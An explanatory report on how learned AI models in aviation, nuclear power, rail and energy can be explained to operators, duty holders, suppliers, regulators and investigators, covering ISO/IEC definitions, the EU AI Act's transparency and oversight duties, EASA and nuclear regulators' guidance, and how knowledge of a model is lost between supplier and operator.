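# Explainability of AI systems in high-risk organisations

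## Explainability and the organisations that need it

Explainability is an AI system's capacity to convey the factors behind its output in a form the person concerned can understand. It has become a practical concern in aviation, nuclear power, rail and energy, where organisations are adopting learned models. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas conventional software follows rules a programmer wrote. People who work with learned models often see the result without the reasons for it.

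A model at a nuclear power plant might monitor a cooling pump's temperatures, flows and vibrations, and flag the pump as anomalous. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), analysts at such plants assess alerts together with the operations and engineering teams, and they have to verify the model's output. This is hard to do from the alert alone, because a bearing may be starting to fail, a sensor may have drifted, or the pump may be fine and the plant running in a way that the training data did not cover. A conventional alarm gives the analyst more information, because it means a reading has passed a fixed limit, and somebody can look up why an engineer chose that limit. With only an anomaly score, the analyst must either ask the control room to stop the pump, which may be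 unnecessary, or wait and risk the pump failing.

### Where a learned model gets its behaviour

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the simplest case to describe, engineers collect N examples, each consisting of an input x and the output y that the model ought to give for it. A computer then searches for the parameter values θ that make the average error over the examples as small as it can:

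θ* = arg min_θ (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output for example i, and L measures how far that output lies from yᵢ. No one enters a rule about bearings. Training tends to encode in the parameters any regularity in the examples that reduces the error, including those an engineer would dismiss as accidents of the data.

The IAEA describes a scheme of this kind for the core cooling system of ETRR-2, a research reactor in Egypt. Each measured signal has its own neural network (a model built from layers of weighted sums), which computes what the sensor should be reading. A large gap between the computed value and the actual reading suggests a faulty sensor, and the computed value can then replace the lost reading. The operator (the person who works with the system's output, such as an analyst, controller, pilot or train driver) can see from the gap which reading is out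 of line, but not why the network computed the value it did.

Reading the parameters does not answer the question either. An engineer who has the file can print every number and repeat the arithmetic exactly. But a large network spreads each regularity over many parameters, and each parameter affects many outputs, so no single number represents "worn bearing". ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. It calls a model without an intelligible structure an opaque box, and a model from which anyone can obtain only the outputs a closed box. A model may be closed only because the company that sold it keeps the file, but releasing the file would not make an opaque model intelligible.

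Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how the loss affects engineers as well as operators. With ordinary software, engineers write down what the system should do, trace each requirement into the code and check the code against it. With a learned model, the training data serve as the specification, and nobody can feasibly trace how a deficient input affects the output. Retraining to correct one error changes the model's behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce other errors. Testing is of limited help because the output can change abruptly between two tested inputs, and testers cannot try every possible camera image. *AI and safety management* (Marsden and Steyer, 2025) similarly finds that, across high-hazard industries, the assurance techniques for conventional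 software do not carry over to large neural networks.

### What counts as an explanation

ISO and IEC have published two definitions of explainability. Under the older standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an explainable system can express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people understand. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026) applies this definition to railways. TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Explainability in this sense depends on the audience, so a display that explains a system to a data scientist may not explain it to a train driver.

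TS 6254 also accepts two kinds of explanation. A rationale gives causes that affected the model's decision, while a justification gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they influenced it. For example, a rise in vibration justifies inspecting a pump even if the model reacted to a temperature sensor. The analyst may be satisfied with that justification at first, but if the pump turns out to be healthy, whoever investigates the error will need the rationale.

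One way to obtain an explanation is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. For example, a small decision tree might raise an alert if vibration is above one value and temperature is above another. If the tree has thousands of branches, a person can read any line of it and still not follow the whole. The IAEA points out that simple models have traditionally relied on hand-tuned inputs, which limits them to problems that depend on a fairly small number of quantities. Another way is to use a separate method to explain the output after the model has computed it. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it can misdescribe how the model reached its output because a separate computation produces it. A common form, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output.

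Explanations can also be global, describing a model's general behaviour, or local, explaining a single output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, give an example of each. Their global example explains a model that uses nine features to predict whether a passenger will take an express or a local train, and shows that longer trips raise the predicted chance of an express. Their local example is a heat map of a photograph that a classifier labelled as a train, showing that the pixels that counted most were on the bogie. An engineer deciding whether to install the pump model needs a global explanation, while the analyst with the pump alert needs a local one. A global explanation would not help the analyst much, because a model can rely on vibration in general and still have flagged this pump for some other reason.

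Transparency is a wider term for the information that an interface or document gives about what a system is doing, why, and within what limits. ISO/IEC distinguish it from explainability. Some of the most useful information concerns the operational domain, the conditions under which a system is designed and shown to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that experts set the domain of one weld-inspection model at images rotated by no more than 30 degrees either way and shifted by no more than 5 millimetres. A person who knows those limits can reject some results without needing an explanation of them.

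### What makes an organisation high-risk

*Safety in the Digital Age* (Le Coze and Antonsen, 2023) discusses aviation, railways, nuclear plants, refineries, pipelines and grids as high-risk and safety-critical systems, along with hospitals and food production. Aviation, nuclear power, rail and energy have much in common. Their accidents are rare and can be very severe, so waiting for failures is a poor way to learn. People in many critical jobs, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and reactor operators, hold licences and work from written procedures. Several independent barriers stand between a single fault and an accident, an arrangement known as defence in depth. Staff report events, including harmless ones, and an external regulator oversees the whole system.

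Some safety requirements followed particular disasters. An accident on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people in 1988. NCC Group (2026) traces the British safety case to Lord Cullen's report on that accident. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Offshore companies must now submit one.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the strictest safety level for railway functions, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years of continuous running. They write that the typical target accuracy for learned models is 80 to 99 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per prediction and many errors are harmless. Still, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time and processes one camera image a second would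 average 36 errors an hour.

Learned models also fit poorly with procedures and event reports. A procedure specifies what to do under a stated condition, and a high anomaly score is hardly such a condition. An event report must give a cause, which the score alone does not provide.

### Five roles and their questions

Five parties have an interest in why the model flagged the pump, and they want to know different things.

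| Role | In the pump example | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The analyst who receives the alert | Should I act on this output now? |
| Duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for safe operation | The plant licensee | Can we show that our use of this model is safe, and under what conditions? |
| Supplier, the organisation that builds or trains the model and delivers it | The software company | Where does the model fail, and what would repair it? |
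| Regulator | The national nuclear safety authority | Does the evidence support what the duty holder claims? |
| Investigator | The team that examines an incident afterwards | What did the model compute, what did the operator see, and did it change the outcome? |

One explanation will rarely serve all five. ISO/IEC observe that developers want an account of the system's inner workings, which end users may not understand. They also observe that an explanation for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness to those workings. An investigator who later relies on the simplified version as a record of what the model did could be misled.

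According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national workplace regulator, the central principle of British health and safety law is that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it. This suggests that responsibility should rest with the duty holder. In practice, much of it can fall on the operator, who watches the system and corrects, overrides or stops it, a task known as human oversight. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", to take responsibility for errors that the person cannot easily identify. Human oversight works only if the operator can tell when to step in and can still reach a safe state in time. The opposite danger is over-reliance, where the operator accepts a wrong output that they could have recognised as wrong.

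### What organisations already use

A model can advise a person who then decides, monitor equipment and alert staff, or act on equipment by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a finer scale of autonomy, which the IAEA follows. At Levels 1 and 2, AI assists or augments human decisions. At Level 3, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at Level 4 it makes them without human intervention.

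A prominent new AI system in aviation is SMART, an advisory tool introduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs the country's air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes it as a planning layer that predicts demand, capacity and the effects of weather, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In June 2026, Air Space Intelligence won the contract to supply it, according to the US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported that the system launched in September, with controllers keeping the final decision. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, described Virginia congressman Don Beyer's doubts about its use at Washington-area airports,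 and reported that a conversation with the head of the FAA relieved some of them. By 11 November the system was in use nationwide, according to Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who already used the company's software to plan flights, had also been sceptical at first. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a manager said it took a while to convince them that the software was only "a decision-making aid".

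The IAEA reports that most proposed AI applications in nuclear power are still pilots. Those already in use are mostly for advice or monitoring. Companies that run boiling water reactors use a model's predictions of moisture in the steam to plan fuel reloads. Several plants use algorithms to sort staff reports of equipment problems by severity. Some utilities now maintain equipment according to its monitored condition instead of at fixed intervals. Tools that search ultrasonic scans for flaws have reached field trials for some reactor components. Researchers have also used a full-scope simulator to test a control-room aid for early fault detection, with positive results for crew performance.

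Britain is at an even earlier stage. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month sandbox that ONR ran, in which regulators and industry worked out together how to assure a new technology before anyone deploys it. The sandbox covered computer vision and data classification, and contributors included Sellafield, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. Systems that would act automatically are mostly still proposals. Adelard lists autonomous vehicles to carry nuclear material around a site and robots for decommissioning, and notes that many proposals are for design or maintenance, where engineers have a better chance of verifying an output before anyone uses it.

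According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, railways do not use machine-learning models in any safety-critical function. They describe production-grade models that detect defects in wheel treads and recognise trackside signals, and they also mention neural networks for the predictive maintenance of track circuits and points. The industry does not yet use AI to detect obstacles on the line, for example. This is one manufacturer's account of its industry, and a survey of railway companies might find exceptions.

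The broadest evidence for energy is a study of AI use by HSE, which covers offshore energy, gas and pipelines, onshore wells and utilities among many other sectors, but not aviation, nuclear power or rail. *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* (Harrison), a law firm's summary of the report HSE published in May 2025, gives the total as over 250 "current and potential uses". *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, by HSE researchers Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), lists 247 uses across 14 sectors, after the removal of 47 duplicates, wish lists and other invalid entries. An anonymous survey between August and November 2024 supplied 150 of the 247, and HSE staff added the rest.

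The total includes both live systems and trials. HSE's *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), the call for contributions, asked for AI "being trialled or used", and Chambers and colleagues do not separate the two. Respondents selected themselves, so the shares cannot be generalised to British industry. Health and safety management, chiefly the drafting of risk assessments and similar documents, made up 25.9 per cent of entries. Monitoring of workers and workplaces made up 16.2 per cent and maintenance 3.6 per cent, while a third fitted no category. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0 per cent. This group is the nearest to automatic action, with models that set fill limits in process plant as conditions change, but it also includes data analysis. Construction, logistics and manufacturing are its most strongly represented sectors. The energy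 examples lean towards inspection, such as drones that examine flare stacks and offshore decks.

Respondents named lack of explainability as a risk in its own right because it complicates both validation and accident investigation. Some did not know what kind of technology they had. For computer vision, 23.5 per cent of answers were "don't know", though the category had only about 25 cases. Chambers and colleagues suspect that these users bought finished camera systems without realising they contained a neural network. A buyer who does not know this has no reason to ask the supplier for an explanation.

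## What the rules require to be explained, and to whom

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require suppliers of some systems to provide information even if the buyer does not ask for it. The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the duty holder a "deployer". Its detailed duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties do not apply yet. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators have so far published only drafts and advice on explaining AI.

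### The AI Act's duties

The supplier's main duty, under *Article 13* of the amended Act on the European Commission's website, is to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The supplier must also provide instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the foreseeable uses that could endanger people. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the inputs the system expects and describe the data used to develop it.

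The Act does not define "interpret", which could mean two things here. In a narrow sense, an analyst interprets an anomaly score by knowing what it stands for. The supplier might state in the instructions, for instance, that seven in ten scores above 0.9 came from pumps with a real fault. In a wider sense, the analyst also has to know why the model gave this pump that score. The article's list suggests that the narrow sense is the minimum, because the supplier has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier whose model has no such ability could apparently still comply, as long as the plant can use the scores properly.

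The Act's preamble supports the wider reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the duty responds to the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems, and deployers should be able to understand how a system works. But a recital can guide how an article is read, not add a duty to it. In ISO/IEC's terms, then, Article 13 clearly requires transparency, but whether it requires explainability is arguable.

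Article 13 covers the information the organisation receives, while Article 14, on human oversight, covers the operator. It obliges suppliers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They should also stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the same wording covers a control-room operator with one minute to act and a maintenance planner with a week.

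Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically record events over their lifetime. Article 26, reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the duty holder to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk. The duty holder must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and tell affected workers before it introduces the system. The article does not require it to pass the supplier's instructions on to the operator, or to check that the operator has understood them.

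Article 4, on staff knowledge, already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. It used to require suppliers and duty holders to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, weakened this to a duty to take measures that support literacy and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. An employer could now plausibly comply by offering a suitable course, regardless of what the staff learn from it. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because the amendments did not change Article 26, which requires competent overseers.

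A duty holder also becomes a provider in law if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a grid company would become a provider if it turned a general-purpose model into a safety component. The original supplier must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, though it can still protect its trade secrets. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

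### Why the Act reaches each sector differently

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Oil production and rail traffic are not on the list.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component". It now means a component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A system used only for efficiency or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union lets the supplier determine the intended purpose.

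The supplier of a model that schedules gas turbine inspections at a power station could describe it as an efficiency tool. But if planners stop inspecting the parts that the model passes, a missed crack could injure someone. Whether Article 13 applies would then depend on whether a failure of the model "would endanger" anyone, or whether the danger comes from the planners' decision to rely on it. The amended article provides no test for this.

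If the model is high-risk, the supplier itself assesses whether the model complies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The Act's own right to an explanation, in Article 86, lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them. It does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power after a model-assisted decision could not use it.

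Trains and aircraft already need approval under their own sector laws, and the EU chose to work through those laws instead of adding a second regime. Only a few articles of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), apply directly to high-risk AI in rail products and drones, and Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 are not among them. The Act instead amended the general aviation regulation and the directive on rail interoperability, so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under these laws for AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, explains that the 2026 amendments extended this obligation to seven more articles of the aviation regulation.

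"Take into account" is weaker than "apply". Article 13 will affect an airline only once aviation rules contain something like it, and their drafters can adapt it. The instruction also covers only Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which contains Articles 12 to 14. The duty to assign competent overseers is in Article 26, which belongs to Section 3, so it does not carry over. Airlines and railways will have to rely on their sectors' existing rules for training and safety management.

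Machinery, which could include an inspection robot at a power station, is now covered in a similar way, through its own sector's law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The Act applies less directly to nuclear power. Its annexes list neither nuclear safety law nor nuclear installations. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, so a safety component there might fall under the Annex III entry on electricity supply. But a reactor's protection system exists to prevent a release of radiation, and arguably has little to do with supply. National regulators license the plant whether or not the entry applies, and plants in Britain, Canada and the United States are outside the Act.

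### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. For the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. The provisions that amend aviation and rail law have applied since 27 July 2026, but they bind only those who write future rules.

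A main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Suppliers therefore have no agreed technical definition of what makes an output interpretable enough.

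Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a supplier put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. The European Union extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A private grid company could install such a unit in 2029 and receive no Article 13 instructions if the supplier first sold the type before December 2027 and has not changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption does not mention retraining, although Adelard pointed out that retraining can change a model's behaviour on every input.

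### Aviation: separate explanations for operators and developers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the other regulators in working out who needs which explanation. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

| Level | Role of the system | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
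| 1 | Supports analysis or decision-making | Decides |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Cooperates with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

The FAA's SMART tool, which leaves the final decision to controllers, would be at Level 1. These levels differ from those on the American nuclear scale, where AI begins to make decisions at Level 3.

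EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. It puts "development & post-ops" explainability under AI assurance and "operational" explainability under human factors. Development and post-ops explainability is for people who don't operate the system, such as engineers, certifiers and investigators. Applicants should identify these people, establish what each group needs to understand, and choose methods that explain it. The system should also indicate how confident it is in an output, detect inputs outside its design limits, and record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour afterwards.

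Operational explainability is for the pilot or controller. The applicant should examine each output that matters to the task and decide what explanation it needs. Each explanation should be valid and unambiguous, with a level of detail that suits the task and the user's expertise. The applicant also has to decide when to show the explanation, based on how urgent the situation is, and the user should be able to ask for more.

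One of EASA's examples, a visual landing guidance system, shows why the separation is useful. Its developers might study heat maps of thousands of runway images to find out whether the model relies on the runway markings or on something beside them. A pilot on final approach has no time to study a heat map and would probably find a warning that visibility has fallen below the system's limits more useful.

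The concept paper is not binding, and EASA does not present it as definitive guidance. EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 12 to 14. The requirement in Article 13 would reach aviation mainly through these specifications. In its summary of the framework, EASA describes transparency and explainability as telling users, organisations and authorities about a system's purpose, limits and assumptions, and what its outputs mean. The amount of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". EASA planned a second notice to apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation, but its September 2026 list of recent AI work does not include one.

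In June 2026, EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds Level 3 applications and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. At Level 3, the user may be remote or absent during the operation. An operational explanation can then help only a remote supervisor, if there is one, so more depends on what engineers and investigators can work out afterwards.

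An applicant would provide evidence of compliance in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, EASA accepts that formal qualification may be unnecessary if somebody fully and independently verifies every output. If staff rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified. For example, an airline that uses a model to detect corrosion in photographs of a fuselage would need less evidence about the model if an inspector examined the whole fuselage anyway than if the inspector examined only the areas the model flagged.

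### Nuclear power: principles without requirements

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the joint position of the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). According to its disclaimer, the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. A system that one of the regulators accepts will not necessarily satisfy the others.

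The regulators compare a learned model with the equipment that reactor operators know. Operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and easily recognise when one misbehaves. They trust their panel because its instruments are predictable and they can check one against another. Many AI systems, however, give the user little information about how they got from the inputs to an output. The operator may then second-guess good advice, or accept everything and stop being an effective backup. In the paper, the regulators ask developers to consider how much the operator needs to know about the system, how the operator or system will recognise the need to intervene, and how control will pass between them, but they do not specify answers.

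The scrutiny a system deserves depends on how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. An unnoticed error in an AI tool that helps design a safety system could do serious harm, but engineers have time to verify the tool's output before using it. A model that adjusts reactor control may act before anyone can check it, so either the model must work properly or sturdier equipment must contain its failures.

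Uses of AI that seem minor also need thought. In one of the regulators' examples, a model analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then trip more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. An explanation of a single recommendation would be unlikely to reveal this danger, because it comes from the combined effect of many reasonable-looking recommendations on another part of the plant.

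For now, the three regulators expect the safety argument to rely mainly on the design around the AI system, and little on explanations. They consider it infeasible at present to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs, and they know of no method to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. They also want documentation that gives users, developers and regulators a common understanding of why the system is safe. If ISO/IEC are right that these groups need different explanations, a single document will probably not be enough.

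Nuclear standards specific to AI were unlikely to appear soon, so the regulators recommend starting from existing ones. A company that wants an AI aid in the control room would compare it with the standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where those standards do not fit, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

A year later, the IAEA still described regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work as nascent. It discusses explainability more directly, and says the developer should choose a technique whose explainability is "commensurate to the application". It adds that explainability usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical applications. The IAEA gives no scale for either property, so the developer has to judge what is commensurate.

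More specifically, it advises that anyone who uses an explanation technique to support a safety claim should understand how the technique works and what its output implies about the system's performance. For example, a heat map centred on a crack in an ultrasonic scan suggests that the model relied on the right part of that scan, but it does not show how many cracks the model misses.

The IAEA also encourages companies to approach their regulator even when an AI application leaves the plant's licensing basis unchanged. They should be ready to explain whether the model is locked or continues to learn, how they will train its users, and what they will do if its performance declines. This advice is expert opinion, not a consensus of member states.

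### Rail and energy: general safety law and security advice

Rail appears to have nothing as developed as EASA's drafts. A European railway introducing a learned model relies mainly on general safety law, in particular Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. Under this regulation, a company planning a significant change must identify the hazards and have an independent body assess its work. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

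This method is hard to apply to learned models. If Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right that no railway uses one in a safety-critical function, there is no similar system for comparison, and there are also few recognised codes to follow. The company must then estimate the risk explicitly, which requires credible failure rates. The method does not require anyone to explain an output to a driver or signaller.

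In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published joint principles on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise infrastructure owners, including energy companies, to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a given use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

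The agencies list poor explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose. They also advise owners to ask vendors how their products use AI, which would have helped the HSE respondents who could not name the technology they had bought. The agencies discourage using large language models for safety decisions and say people should remain responsible for functional safety. Their principles are voluntary and do not define what a sufficient explanation would contain.

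### How the texts compare

| Text | Who receives the explanation | When | How detailed | How to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The duty holder, through instructions; the operator, through the system's design | On delivery and during use | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The supplier's conformity assessment, which is a self-assessment for electricity supply |
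| EASA's drafts | Operators; separately, developers, authorities and investigators | At a moment suited to the task; also in development and after operation | Fit for the safety and operational context | Evidence to the aviation authority |
| Joint nuclear paper | Users, developers and regulators | Before deployment and throughout the system's life | No set level; more scrutiny as consequences and autonomy increase | Through each country's existing licensing system |
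| IAEA report | Mainly the user | From the choice of model onwards | Commensurate to the application | Through discussion with the national regulator |
| CISA principles | The infrastructure owner, from its vendors | When buying and while operating | Not specified | Voluntary |

The texts differ most on timing. EASA asks the applicant to fit the explanation to the time the operator has. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system while it runs, but does not specify how quickly they must be able to understand an output. Under its wording, a full and accurate explanation that takes five minutes to read could count as transparency even if the reader has only one minute to decide.

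Every text that sets a level of detail for explanations uses a relative term, such as "appropriately", "fit" or "commensurate". A good argument for this is that a pump analyst and a pilot need different information, and a rule that prescribed one explanation technique would soon be out of date. But none of these terms gives a regulator a threshold for rejecting an explanation, or requires a supplier to show that the explanation helps operators make better decisions.

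### What the duty holder has to decide

Article 26 expressly leaves the duty holder free to organise its own staff and activities for human oversight. In practice, the organisation decides how many systems one person watches, how quickly that person must respond, and whether they can overrule the model without justifying a lost hour of production. It must also decide what "competence" means for a particular model, since the article sets no syllabus or test.

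The duty holder's procedures must also cover disagreement between the analyst and the model. For example, the model may flag a pump and the explanation may give vibration as the reason, but the analyst finds the vibration normal. The Act allows the analyst to disregard the alert, but it does not specify whether a second person must agree or how long the pump may keep running in the meantime. A nuclear licensee or a railway has even more to decide, because it has no binding text on explanations.

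Many of these decisions depend on information that only the supplier has, such as the failures found in testing. Where the Act does not apply, or exempts an older system, the duty holder will probably need a purchase contract that requires the supplier to provide this information.

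## How knowledge of a model is lost between supplier and operator

There are things about a learned model that nobody knows, so a purchase contract cannot oblige the supplier to share them. Other things are recorded in a test log or remembered by an engineer but never reach the analyst who has to act on an alert. These two gaps need different remedies, and following the pump model from the first request to its later updates helps to distinguish them.

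### From the request to the test results

Suppose a nuclear plant asks a software company for a system that detects failing pumps. In a conventional system, anyone who questions an alarm can trace it to a written requirement, for instance that the alarm should sound when a bearing stays above a certain temperature for 30 seconds.

Adelard explains that a learned model breaks this chain because the supplier's examples of healthy and failing pumps replace detailed requirements. The engineers know what they wanted and can observe how the model behaves, but no document connects the two.

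Adelard considers this hard to avoid. If someone could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the system without AI. Companies tend to use learned models for tasks that call for judgement, where there may be no single right answer. Engineers then cannot list every way the model might fail, and it can be unclear whether a given output is a failure.

In American nuclear plants, this loss of knowledge is also a legal obstacle to using AI. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) notes that federal quality rules require a documented design basis and full traceability of a system's logic. Largely for this reason, plants have used AI only in non-safety roles.

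Some of the missing detail is in the labels on the training data. To train the pump model, somebody has to decide which pumps in the plant's records were failing. A pump with a seized bearing clearly counts, but one whose bearing a technician replaced early as a precaution could be labelled either way, and the person who chooses the label may not record why. Over hundreds of records, these decisions partly determine what a high anomaly score means. The supplier may remember the labelling policy, but the analyst who receives an alert two years later probably doesn't know it. Adelard expects such inconsistencies between the requirements as the designers understand them and as the data represent them.

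The supplier then runs the model on a set of test cases to find where it fails. Developers change the data or the model, then train and test again, often several times. Adelard warns that they can fit the model to the test cases this way, so that the final score overstates its performance at the plant. A buyer who sees only that score cannot tell how many rounds came before it, or which failures the developers tried to repair.

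The score also does not show whether a particular alert is false, which is what the analyst most needs to know. A fixed model should make the same error every time it receives the same input, so its errors are not random. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs cause errors, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as if they were random. The duty holder can then use an error rate only to estimate how many false alerts to expect in a year.

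British nuclear sites have to justify a computer-based safety system by showing that its developers followed good practice throughout and by obtaining an independent assessment of the finished system. Both are difficult with a learned model, because good practice for developing one is still unsettled and independent assessors can often do little more than test it from the outside.

### From the purchase to the updates

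The company that sells the pump model may not have built all of it. Adelard notes that suppliers sometimes adapt another company's model, or run their own on a third party's computers. A supplier that adapts a model may be unable to say what data the original was trained on. Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code generated by language models, which a buyer would have little reason to suspect.

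At installation, the supplier's engineers know what input the model expects, and the plant's engineers know what their sensors send. Problems arise if neither group asks the other. Suppose the plant's database repeats a sensor's last reading whenever the connection drops. The plant's engineers have known this for years and don't think to mention it, but a model trained on data without such gaps may interpret the repeated readings as a pump running very steadily. To catch such mismatches, Adelard recommends that organisations map the whole arrangement around the model, including the people who fill its databases.

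The plant's staff then turn the supplier's instructions into procedures and training. Even where the AI Act requires the supplier to state the model's known limitations, they decide which ones analysts need to know. A limitation such as "not tested on pumps restarted within the last hour" is easy to cut from a two-page procedure.

An operator may see little more of a model than a number and a colour on the console. Adelard distinguishes between systems that give information and systems that give advice. Operators can usually check information against another source, but they will find it much harder to know what range of advice a system might give, and why. A display can add to the problem by showing a model's estimate beside an ordinary instrument reading in the same style. Adelard wants displays to show which information deserves less trust, but admits that this is difficult when the system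 is meant to make information easier to read.

Operators may also assume that the model has taken into account everything they know. For example, an analyst who knows that a technician serviced the pump yesterday might take an alert too seriously, not realising that the model had no access to the maintenance log.

With experience, the analyst learns things about the model that the supplier does not know, for instance that it tends to flag one pump after every start-up. An update can make this knowledge wrong, because retraining may change how the model responds to that pump. Unless someone tells the analyst about the update, and ideally which outputs changed in testing, the analyst may go on ignoring alerts that are now genuine. A model that nobody updates can also become less reliable as conditions at the plant move away from the training data. Adelard warns that users may still trust it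 because it performed well at first.

### Which losses an organisation can remedy

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell attributed the opacity of machine learning to secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the scale of the models.

A supplier might keep its test failures secret, or the name of the company whose model it adapted. Before it buys, a duty holder can make disclosure a condition of the contract, if necessary only to a few named engineers under a confidentiality agreement. This works less well for a small company with only one possible supplier.

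Even when the supplier has disclosed everything, the operator may lack the technical knowledge to use it. A full test report is of little use to a plant where nobody can interpret a false-negative rate. The plant can train or hire someone, or pay an independent assessor. One engineer who can translate the report into a few plain rules may be enough.

Some models are too large for even experts with full access to understand, and contracts and staff training cannot change that. An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing an interpretable model, or limit the harm by relying less on the output of a model it cannot explain.

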